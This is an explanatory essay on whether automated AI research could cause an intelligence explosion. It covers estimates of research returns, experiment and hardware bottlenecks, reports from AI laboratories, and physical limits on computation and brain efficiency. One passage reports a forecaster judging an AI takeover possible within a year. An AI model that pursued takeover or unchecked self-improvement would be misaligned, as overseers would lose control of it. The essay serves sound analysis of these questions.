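The returns to research, r, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles once. If the software does all the research itself on a fixed stock of hardware, doubling its quality doubles the research it does each month.

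With r at 1.2, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, for quality to double. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much research as the last. But the software doing that research is twice as good as before, so the doubling takes 1.78/2, or about 0.89, times as long. With r at 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long as the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so doublings get faster only if r is above one. In the earlier notation for hyperbolic growth, b equals 1 − 1/r.

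The table shows how much this matters over ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each doubling takes | All ten take | The tenth takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 25 years | 4.8 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | 16 days |

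Computer chips pass this test easily. Over about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled some 20 times while the research effort behind it doubled only about four times, so r is about 5. Intel's progress still didn't become explosive, because its chips weren't doing all the research.

The same goes for whole societies. The values in Kremer's fuller equation imply an r of about 2, yet growth stopped accelerating once better technology no longer led to more people. Software that can do research would restore that link, because improving the software would also increase the number of researchers. This is the best reason to expect self-improving machines to behave less like the societies of the past century and more like earlier ones.

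### How large is r for AI?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this test central to the debate in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. They used the history of software to argue that automated AI research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. Both also contributed to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a broader assessment. The group of 22 includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate their own research.

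Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are much wider: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these ranges include values below 1, so in those areas the data are compatible with a process that slows down.

Chan and colleagues use the average of the central estimates to calculate how quickly progress would speed up after full automation. They start from evidence that better software now halves the computation needed to train a given system every 4.5 months. If each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

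That 76% is lower than an r of about 1.4 would give in the simple version above. The averaged estimates also imply that twice as many researchers working at once get 2.6 times as much done. This is odd, because researchers working at once often duplicate each other's efforts, and economists usually assume that doubling their number at most doubles progress. If it exactly doubled progress, with the same r, each doubling of software efficiency would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. A difference of six months hardly matters, but software would have to become nearly 4,000 times more efficient before the pace rose tenfold, rather than about 360 times, and nobody knows whether it can improve that much. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below one.

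The estimates of r have deeper problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some software ideas work well only on large computers, so part of what looks like a return to research may be a return to hardware, and r would be lower if hardware stopped growing. Most estimates also err in the opposite direction by leaving out the large improvements made after a model's initial training.

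Another question is what A measures. Ord observes that a model in which software becomes more efficient describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because a company gets ever more researchers of the same quality. He regards this as a lower limit, since the researchers could also work on making themselves cleverer. If many ordinary minds can't replace one much better mind, making the researchers cleverer is worth more than the model allows.

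### Twenty million researchers, one set of computers

Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers a single company could run. OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. In one test, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that lasted up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's.

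Vinding's objection about limited hardware also applies here, because AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If 20 million artificial researchers had to share the experiments that 2,000 people run today, each would get one ten-thousandth as many as each person runs now.

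Self-improving machines might choose their experiments much better, or learn more from small ones. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from tiny ones, but some ideas can only be judged at full scale. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, which suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself, because it makes experiments and training runs cheaper by the same factor, and companies use the savings to train larger models. Nobody outside the companies has good data on whether experiments have to grow this way.

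A second kind of bottleneck arises if AI is good at improving only some parts of its own software. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computation, and AI cuts the computation for one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes only about twice as efficient, and improving that step further barely helps. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts". They also think AI could get rapidly better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at everything else. That would count as an explosion by the definition used here, but it would be much less useful than one that covered all tasks.

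The bottlenecks need not stay fixed, because better AI brings AI companies more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Intel reinvested its profits in the same way. This loop can run only as fast as factories and power stations are built.

### How short can a cycle be?

The formula with r assumes that software improves continuously, but in practice a new version can't help with the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the time it takes to finish a version the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth could ever reach infinity.

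His result has two conditions. First, the cycles must shrink so fast that their total length is finite, as when each takes half as long as the one before. Second, the improvements must add up without limit. The second condition is easy to meet, even if each cycle adds less than the one before, but the first is very hard. If cycles have a minimum length, only a finite number fit before any date, and their finite improvements add up to a finite total, however large each one is.

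This rules out a singularity in the strict sense, but it still allows a very large explosion. Software that became ten times better every three months would be 10,000 times better after a year, without any cycle getting shorter. The usual models treat faster-than-exponential growth and a singularity as the same thing. Ord's work separates them, and he thinks we should expect faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity if the feedback is strong.

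He describes a plausible course in four phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential progress. As AI takes over, the cycles shorten and the growth rate climbs. Then the cycles reach their minimum length, and progress is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off at some ceiling.

The second exponential rate depends on the slowest necessary step. An AI system can rewrite the instructions that surround it in seconds, but Ord doubts that a fixed model could get very far that way. The initial training of a leading model can take three months or more, so the 16-day doubling in the table would require a quicker method, such as repeatedly retraining parts of an existing model. Developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. Human societies have such cycles too, but one of their slowest is raising and educating each new researcher, which machines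 can skip.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, with no further growth in staff or computing power. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI systems.

1. The efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, and so has the research effort that goes into it. That gives an r of about 1.
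2. Doubling the efficiency of the software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. With r at 1, those 4.5 points have to double the amount of research that gets done, or the next doubling will take longer. Spread evenly, that is about 15% more research for each point.

They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

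Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and employs two of the team, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean only 4% a point. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. One study that Cunningham and colleagues list puts the yearly improvement in efficiency at tenfold rather than threefold. If that is right and research effort still only tripled, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below their estimate of 9%. Another study's figure of 2.5-fold would raise the threshold to 18%. Their conclusion that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but changing this one disputed input can reverse it.

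Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculated that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong, or about three and a half times as strong if the true productivity gain is twofold. Naam previously had to argue from Intel, but there are now some data on AI itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

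### What the laboratories report

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies. According to Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are an input to research, and programmers may produce more of them simply because they no longer have to type them.

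A more relevant figure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic says this rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Even such a fast rise could have a modest effect on the pace of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Since AI does help with the rest, the true speedup could be higher.

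Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Its 2025 models made the better choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI presumably expected a return on that spending, but the share may have started near zero. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 failed some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

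None of this had clearly changed the overall pace by the summer. In the spring of 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Mythos looked like a jump, but it was one model, and an unusually large amount of computing power might explain it. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

### A possible doubling in late 2026

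Later that autumn METR published a report on Anthropic's internal research that changed many people's minds. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a Noahpinion post by the economist Noah Smith, describes the main findings. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Outsiders can't check the report because it relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's private measure of ability.

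According to Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Anthropic then acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. Woodhouse, who made a video about this for the Midas Project, an AI campaign group, also says the company has now largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. If his account is right, Anthropic's September finding is already out of date. However, "could be" is cautious, and a recent doubling may not last.

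If METR's finding is correct, the feedback is real and already large, but even a lasting doubling in the pace of research wouldn't show whether r is above one. AI could double the pace once, by taking over the tasks it can do, and progress could then continue at the new speed. This happens when r is exactly one, and when r is below one the gain slowly fades. The acceleration sustains itself only if the doubled pace leads to a further increase without more staff or hardware.

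Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that AI progress has sped up but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as they have in other fields. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where in about three years models went from unreliable addition to what he describes as the solution of a famous open problem. He may be right about the parts of AI research that reward persistence and a wide knowledge of existing methods. But mathematical proofs don't require experiments, which are the bottleneck that matters most in the dispute over r.

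Forecasters have moved towards shorter timelines. In 2018, Christiano gave reasons to doubt that machines would repeat the jump from apes to humans. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Zvi thinks fully automated AI research in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and that some people are overreacting to a few points on a graph. Many of these forecasters were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little to the evidence in it.

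## What limits does physics set on computation?

The feedback between AI and AI research has to level off eventually, however strong it becomes. People can raise limits that come from a shortage of chips or electricity. The four limits in this table come from the laws of physics, so no invention will remove them unless those laws turn out to be wrong.

| What it restricts | Limit | Size |
|---|---|---|
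| Heat from erasing one bit (Landauer) | k·T·ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Operations per second (Margolus–Levitin) | 2E/πħ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram |
| Stored information (Bekenstein) | 2πRE/(ħc·ln 2) | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere |
| Speed of signals | c | 43 milliseconds to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter |

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is temperature in kelvin, E is energy, R is the radius of the region, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. All four limits restrict computation rather than intelligence, and a better program can do more with the same computer.

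### The heat from erasing a bit

In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that opens and closes a door between two halves of a box of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one half heats up without anyone doing work on the gas. That seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, never falls. The usual answer is that the being has to remember what it saw, and clearing its memory gives off heat. This answer relies on a 1961 finding by Rolf Landauer of IBM, recounted in Physics World, that erasing a bit must release at least k·T·ln 2 of heat.

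Suppose a machine resets a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. The cell's two possible starting states become one, but the basic laws of physics can run backwards, so two different states of the world never merge. A trace of the cell's original value must therefore survive somewhere. If no other part of the computer records it, it survives in the motion of nearby molecules. That adds k·ln 2 to the entropy of the surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which means at least k·T·ln 2 of heat at temperature T.

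The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is tiny. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule, which at this minimum is enough to erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature. Physicists first measured the heat from a single erasure in 2012. They used a laser to hold a microscopic bead in a trap with two wells, and tracked the bead as it moved between them (Johnston, 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*).

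The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a computer in deep space, at about 3 kelvin, could erase a hundred times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. Refrigerating a computer on Earth gives no such advantage, because pumping the heat into a warm room uses up all the energy the cold saves.

### Computing without erasing

Seth Lloyd (2000) explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that only logical operations that lose information have to give off this heat. In the 1950s John von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must give off this much. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output knows the input. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it loses information when the output is 0, which could have come from three different pairs of inputs.

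Even AND can be computed without losing information. A Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and both inputs are still available. Applying the same gate again undoes the operation.

Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can avoid erasure. The machine

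1. runs the program with reversible gates and keeps every intermediate result,
2. copies the answer into blank memory, and
3. runs the program backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blanks.

A computer using Bennett's method ends with the input and the answer, and erases nothing. But it takes about twice as long and needs enough memory for all the intermediate results. As *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* recounts, computer scientists spent several decades after Bennett's paper improving the trade-off between time and memory.

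Saving energy also means running slowly. In the usual electronic designs, heat per operation falls in proportion to speed. A circuit that runs 100 times slower gives off a hundredth of the heat per operation, but it takes 100 such circuits to do the same work each second. Reversible computing therefore uses less energy but more hardware, which is worthwhile only if circuits are cheap compared with power. Correcting errors also produces heat, which slowing down doesn't eliminate. A random error is unwanted information, and a computer must give off at least k·T·ln 2 of heat for each bit of it removed.

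Reversible computing is still at an early stage. Vaire Computing, a start-up that the reversible-computing researcher Mike Frank joined, planned a first chip for 2025 that would recover some of the energy used in an arithmetic circuit, and an AI processor for 2027. It put its long-term goal, a 4,000-fold energy saving, ten to fifteen years away. In a comment under DaemonicSigil's *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, Frank wrote that the approach has overheads of its own, that engineers need to analyse specific mechanisms in much more detail, and that a lot of work remains before anyone can prove these ideas practical.

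### How fast can matter compute?

Landauer's limit concerns the energy a computer turns into heat. A computer's maximum speed depends on how much energy it contains, even if none of that energy becomes heat. In quantum mechanics, a system with more energy can change faster, and a system in its lowest energy state doesn't change at all. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest energy state needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one state to a fully distinguishable one, such as from 0 to 1. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule.

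Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. Its usual modern form is mc²/h, where h = 2πħ. For one kilogram, this gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin figure. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

Lloyd applied the newer result to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among more circuits wouldn't raise the total, because each circuit would get less energy and run more slowly.

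The memory of Lloyd's laptop would be radiation at about 600 million kelvin, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, the laptop would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts to get rid of the errors. This is slightly more than the sun's output, and at that rate energy equal to the laptop's entire mass-energy would pass through it in less than a nanosecond. Gravity may lower the top speed further. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits a thousand times stricter than Lloyd's for parallel computation and a billion times stricter for computation that has to happen in sequence.

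Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter, which is a more useful guide. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored a bit and each bit could change 10¹⁵ times per second, the computer could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Experimental quantum computers were storing bits on single nuclei in 2000, though each computer had fewer than ten bits.

Heat would stop this machine long before it reached its top speed. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, roughly 170 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Landauer's limit therefore constrains a computer made of ordinary matter far more than the speed limit does, unless nearly all of the computation is reversible.

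The physical limits on computation are very high, but hardware can't keep improving at its historical rate for many centuries before reaching them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that pace, going from 10¹⁵ operations per second, which a single modern AI chip can perform, to 10⁴⁰ would take about 140 years. This generously counts each floating-point operation (FLOP) as one elementary operation, but correcting for that would change the date by decades at most.

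### How much can a region store?

Jacob Bekenstein derived his limit on information from black holes. An object's entropy is, in effect, the amount of information needed to specify its exact state. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from the outside world, so the black hole's entropy must rise by at least as much to satisfy the second law of thermodynamics. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, and the smallest possible increase in that area depends on the object's energy and size. The object's energy and size therefore limit how much entropy, and so how much information, it can contain.

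For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, Bekenstein's limit is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's laptop stores only about 2 × 10³¹, because radiation at that energy and volume has too few possible states to hold more. Only a black hole reaches the limit. A black hole with a mass of one kilogram would be 3 × 10⁻²⁷ metres across and hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five petabytes, which is less than a large data centre stores. It would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. Physicists don't yet have the theory of quantum gravity they would need to determine whether anyone could read the answer from its radiation.

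These limits rule out a singularity in the strict sense. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began, on about 10⁹⁰ bits held in matter.

### How large can one mind be?

The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a computer can work together. Light would take 43 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter. Real signals have to go around the planet, and light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a message to the other side of the world takes at least 100 milliseconds.

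The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, so a signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine hundreds of kilometres wide could therefore send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain can. Many nerve fibres are far slower. At one metre per second, a signal takes 150 milliseconds to cross the same 15 centimetres, which is longer than a signal in optical fibre takes to reach the opposite side of the Earth.

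The faster a machine thinks, the smaller it has to be to keep signal delays short relative to its thinking. Bostrom's speed superintelligence, running at 10,000 times human speed, would have to fit within 45 metres for a signal to cross it in the equivalent of 1.5 milliseconds of human thought. If it were spread around the planet, a message to the far side would take the equivalent of about 17 minutes. Its distant parts could still cooperate, but more like colleagues exchanging letters than like parts of one brain. Very fast minds are therefore likely to be physically compact, and a fast planet-sized intelligence will probably be a collective.

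Lloyd measures this effect by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a computer by the time the computer needs to flip a bit. For his laptop the ratio is about ten billion, so most of its work would have to be parallel. Getting data in and out also takes time. Through a single channel carrying a trillion bits per second, a computer that stored 10²³ bits would need more than 3,000 years to read its memory once.

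### The brain's 20 watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature the Landauer limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so 20 watts could power at most 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. The brain's efficiency relative to this limit depends on how much computing it does.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He considers estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The table divides the brain's 20 watts by each of these figures.

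| Brain's computation (FLOP per second) | Energy per FLOP (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 670 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.7 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 67,000 |
| 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 6.7 |

The last row is close to the limit because one of Carlsmith's methods uses Landauer's principle to estimate how much computation the brain's energy supply would allow. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs per second. Carlsmith doesn't think the method is airtight, since it depends on how much the brain erases for each useful step.

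On his central estimate, the brain uses millions of times more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit. But a multiplication involves many bits, so the actual gap is smaller. We also can't work out how much energy a particular thought uses from the brain's total power of 20 watts. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) reports a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who found that the brain uses only 5% more energy during demanding tasks than at rest.

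Even without any gain in efficiency, physics allows far more thinking than happens now. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, enough to run about a million human brains, at 20 watts each, for every living person. If there is a ceiling near present human ability, a shortage of energy can't be the cause.

### Is the brain already close to its practical limit?

In *Brain Efficiency*, the engineer Jacob Cannell (2022) argued that comparing the brain with the Landauer limit, k·T·ln 2, is misleading because that much energy is enough only for an unreliable bit. Molecules move randomly at any temperature above absolute zero, and this motion can flip a switch whose energy barrier is too low. He estimated that a reliable switch needs about one electronvolt, or 40 k·T, nearly 60 times the Landauer limit.

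Cannell then calculated how much energy a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, would need. He assumed that it does something like a multiplication with eight-bit precision, using a flow of charged particles rather than digital logic. This takes about 100,000 particles, because with fewer, random variation would make the result too imprecise. At a tenth of an electronvolt per particle, one multiplication uses about 540,000 times the Landauer limit. If the brain does 10¹⁵ of these per second, most of its apparent waste disappears, and the gap shrinks from a factor of 6.7 million to about 12.

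He separately estimated the minimum power needed to send signals along the brain's wiring, at about a watt for reliable signalling, and concluded that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limits for a computer of its size. He also thinks this explains why the brain is slow. A similar brain that ran a million times faster would use about 10 megawatts, and if it were the same size it would be much hotter than the surface of the sun.

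The efficiency of brains affects how far an intelligence explosion could go. If brains are a million times less efficient than physics allows, machines that match people could still have about two decades of hardware progress ahead of them, and self-improvement might bring those gains much sooner. If brains are nearly optimal, most of the possible improvement will already have been made when the first machine matches a brain's ability and efficiency.

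The synapse calculation depends heavily on the assumption of eight-bit precision. The number of particles needed roughly quadruples with each extra bit, and Cannell cites measurements that put average synapses at about five bits. At five bits, the minimum energy would be 64 times lower, and the gap would be a factor of nearly 800 rather than 12. He argues, however, that synapses vary and that the most precise ones dominate the total.

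In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes (2023) disputes the energy calculation for wires. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use the energy needed for one bit as the signal passes. Byrnes answers that physics sets no minimum energy for moving information. For example, all the data on Earth travels around the sun every year using almost no energy. In a short wire on a chip, the voltage rises everywhere at almost the same time, so the signal is not copied from tile to tile.

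Byrnes thinks that chips waste energy in their wires because engineers use the same voltage to switch transistors and to send signals. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a clear signal down a wire. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so sending signals at 500 millivolts uses at most about a million times more energy than necessary. He describes several ways to avoid this waste, such as tiny voltage converters or mechanical switches, but doubts that manufacturers will get them working in commercial chips soon. Cannell's tile model gives a formula that agrees well with the losses in real chips, and he took this as support for the model. Byrnes showed that ordinary circuit theory predicts similar losses at 500 millivolts, so the agreement doesn't favour the tile model.

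DaemonicSigil disputed the claim about reliable erasure. In his model, a controller lowers the barrier between the two states of a bit, slowly raises the energy of the unwanted state until the particle has moved to the other state, and then restores the barrier. The average energy used can approach k·T·ln 2 while the chance of failure stays extremely small. Cannell objected that this was only an average over many attempts. But the calculation averages the energy used, and the erasure succeeds almost every time. Frank, whose 40 k·T figure Cannell had quoted, said he had been describing conventional circuits, which throw away all of a signal's energy. He agreed that more complicated methods can in theory do better, but said that they take longer and that most analyses ignore the energy needed to control them.

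Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel organised a small prize for checking Cannell's argument, and over a hundred technical comments followed. The winners included Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and a commenter called spxtr, who worked through the example of a coaxial cable that would lose less energy than Cannell's claimed minimum. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel, who calls himself a layman, wrote that he had strongly sympathised with Cannell's argument at first but now thought the tile model "likely invalid". He still found many of Cannell's points about the design of brains and computers sensible.

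The critics seem right that Cannell didn't find a limit of physics. His figures are more useful as estimates for circuits that work roughly like present ones, and by those estimates the brain looks impressively efficient. Whether engineers can build much better circuits depends on manufacturing.

A brain with perfectly efficient synapses could still think inefficiently. One commenter on the contest pointed out that a synaptic operation is an internal step, whereas a FLOP is a calculation with a usable answer. A person uses billions of synaptic operations to do a long multiplication that a pocket calculator does in very few steps. Carlsmith likewise warns that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

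The brain's efficiency may also matter less in practice than Cannell suggested. A machine that needed 1,000 times the brain's power would use 20 kilowatts, which costs about two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That would be cheap for a machine that could do a scientist's work. Inefficiency would matter more for how many such machines could run. A reply under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculates that all the power the world produces, which it puts at under 5 terawatts, would run at most 250 million of them. An inefficient machine could therefore surpass any individual person, but such machines might have trouble outnumbering humanity without far more power stations.

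### Can energy measure intelligence?

If physicists knew how many joules a given amount of intelligence requires, they could convert a limit on energy into a limit on intelligence. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures that partly provide this conversion. The first is the number of new bits a system learns about the structure of its environment per joule. The second measures control, also in bits per joule, based on how many distinguishable outcomes the system could reliably bring about with its actions.

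For learning, the paper derives a maximum of 1/(k·T·ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. The proof combines two known results. The entropy a system produces limits how much information it can gain from its data, and the system can't learn more about the world than its data contain. For control, the paper only suggests that a limit of similar size is plausible.

The learning limit holds only for systems that work in a closed cycle, meaning that they reuse their memory and the energy needed to clear it is counted. Takahashi and Hayashi show why this condition is necessary. If a learner is given blank memory, it can copy any number of bits from its environment with reversible gates and give off almost no heat, provided it works slowly enough. Its bits per joule then have no upper limit, because the energy used to blank the memory isn't counted.

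They also work through an example with two small language models, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. The larger model predicts a test text better by 0.46 bits per token, or about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an extra 4.4 billion joules, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule. Comparing this figure with the limit, which is 21 orders of magnitude higher, means little because doubling the length of the test text would double the measured efficiency without any change in the models. Takahashi and Hayashi accept that the figure depends on such conventions, and present their measures as a way to compare systems under fixed rules rather than as a universal score.

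Their limit also doesn't measure how useful the bits are. A telephone directory contains far more information than Newton's laws of motion, but the laws help far more in reaching the moon. The paper itself notes that learning a lot of structure doesn't guarantee success at reaching goals, which is what general intelligence means here. Nobody has yet proved a minimum amount of energy for a given level of intelligence, so we can't infer a ceiling on intelligence from limits on computation without knowing how well a mind could use the computation it has.

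## Do practical limits bind long before the physical ones?

Today's AI chips do about 10¹³ operations per joule, and the Landauer limit would allow roughly three million times as many. People who accept both numbers still disagree about how much of that gap engineers can close. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post from December 2025, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers wrote that AI had one or perhaps two years left of progress from larger models and more computation. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, published by Forethought in March 2025, put the total room for improvement at up to 32 orders of magnitude.

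### Moving data costs more than calculating

Dettmers, known for compressing AI models to run on cheaper hardware, thinks most forecasters forget that computation happens in a physical place. A chip has to bring numbers together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors have made the combining very efficient, but a number at the far side of the chip still has to travel. For example, a processor's L1 cache, a small memory, uses the same technology as the larger L2 and L3 caches but is faster because it is closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic. According to Dettmers, the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance, and memory now fills almost the whole area of a chip. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip capable of 10¹⁹ operations per second, but no memory could keep it supplied with data.

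Reading data from memory slows language models badly. To produce each token, usually a few letters of text, a model has to read every weight (adjustable number) it uses. If it uses 100 billion 16-bit weights, it reads 200 gigabytes per token. New Electronics' *A Bitter Lesson* reports that memory delays limit models more than arithmetic speed does when they answer questions.

Dettmers claims that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on tricks that work only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and shorter number formats. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 helped a great deal, but few bits are left to remove. He expects the remaining gains, from better connections between chips in a rack, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

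Dettmers also compares computers with human brains, which he says can't get any bigger because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food for two larger brains. He thinks digital computers are close to a similar limit. The comparison only weakly supports his argument, since a data centre can get a second power line. Dettmers has also been too pessimistic about manufacturing before. As a doctoral student, commenting under the name tim_dettmers, he wrote that stacking memory in layers produced so many faulty chips that it was barely worth doing. Stacked memory is now standard in AI chips, and his 2025 post lists it among the improvements.

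### Linear progress from exponential resources

The rest of the case is economic. Dettmers thinks that in every field, equal steps of progress take exponentially growing resources. Materials and machines get in each other's way when concentrated in one place, and most new ideas in a mature field are refinements of old ones. His example is particle physics, where experiments now cost billions and have mostly ruled theories out.

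Suppose each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points to a model's score. If the price of computation falls tenfold between increases, each increase costs the same. If the price stops falling, a company that has just spent $1 billion needs $10 billion for the next increase, $100 billion for the one after that and then $1 trillion. Dettmers says AI has just moved from the first situation to the second, which is why he thinks it has so little time left to improve.

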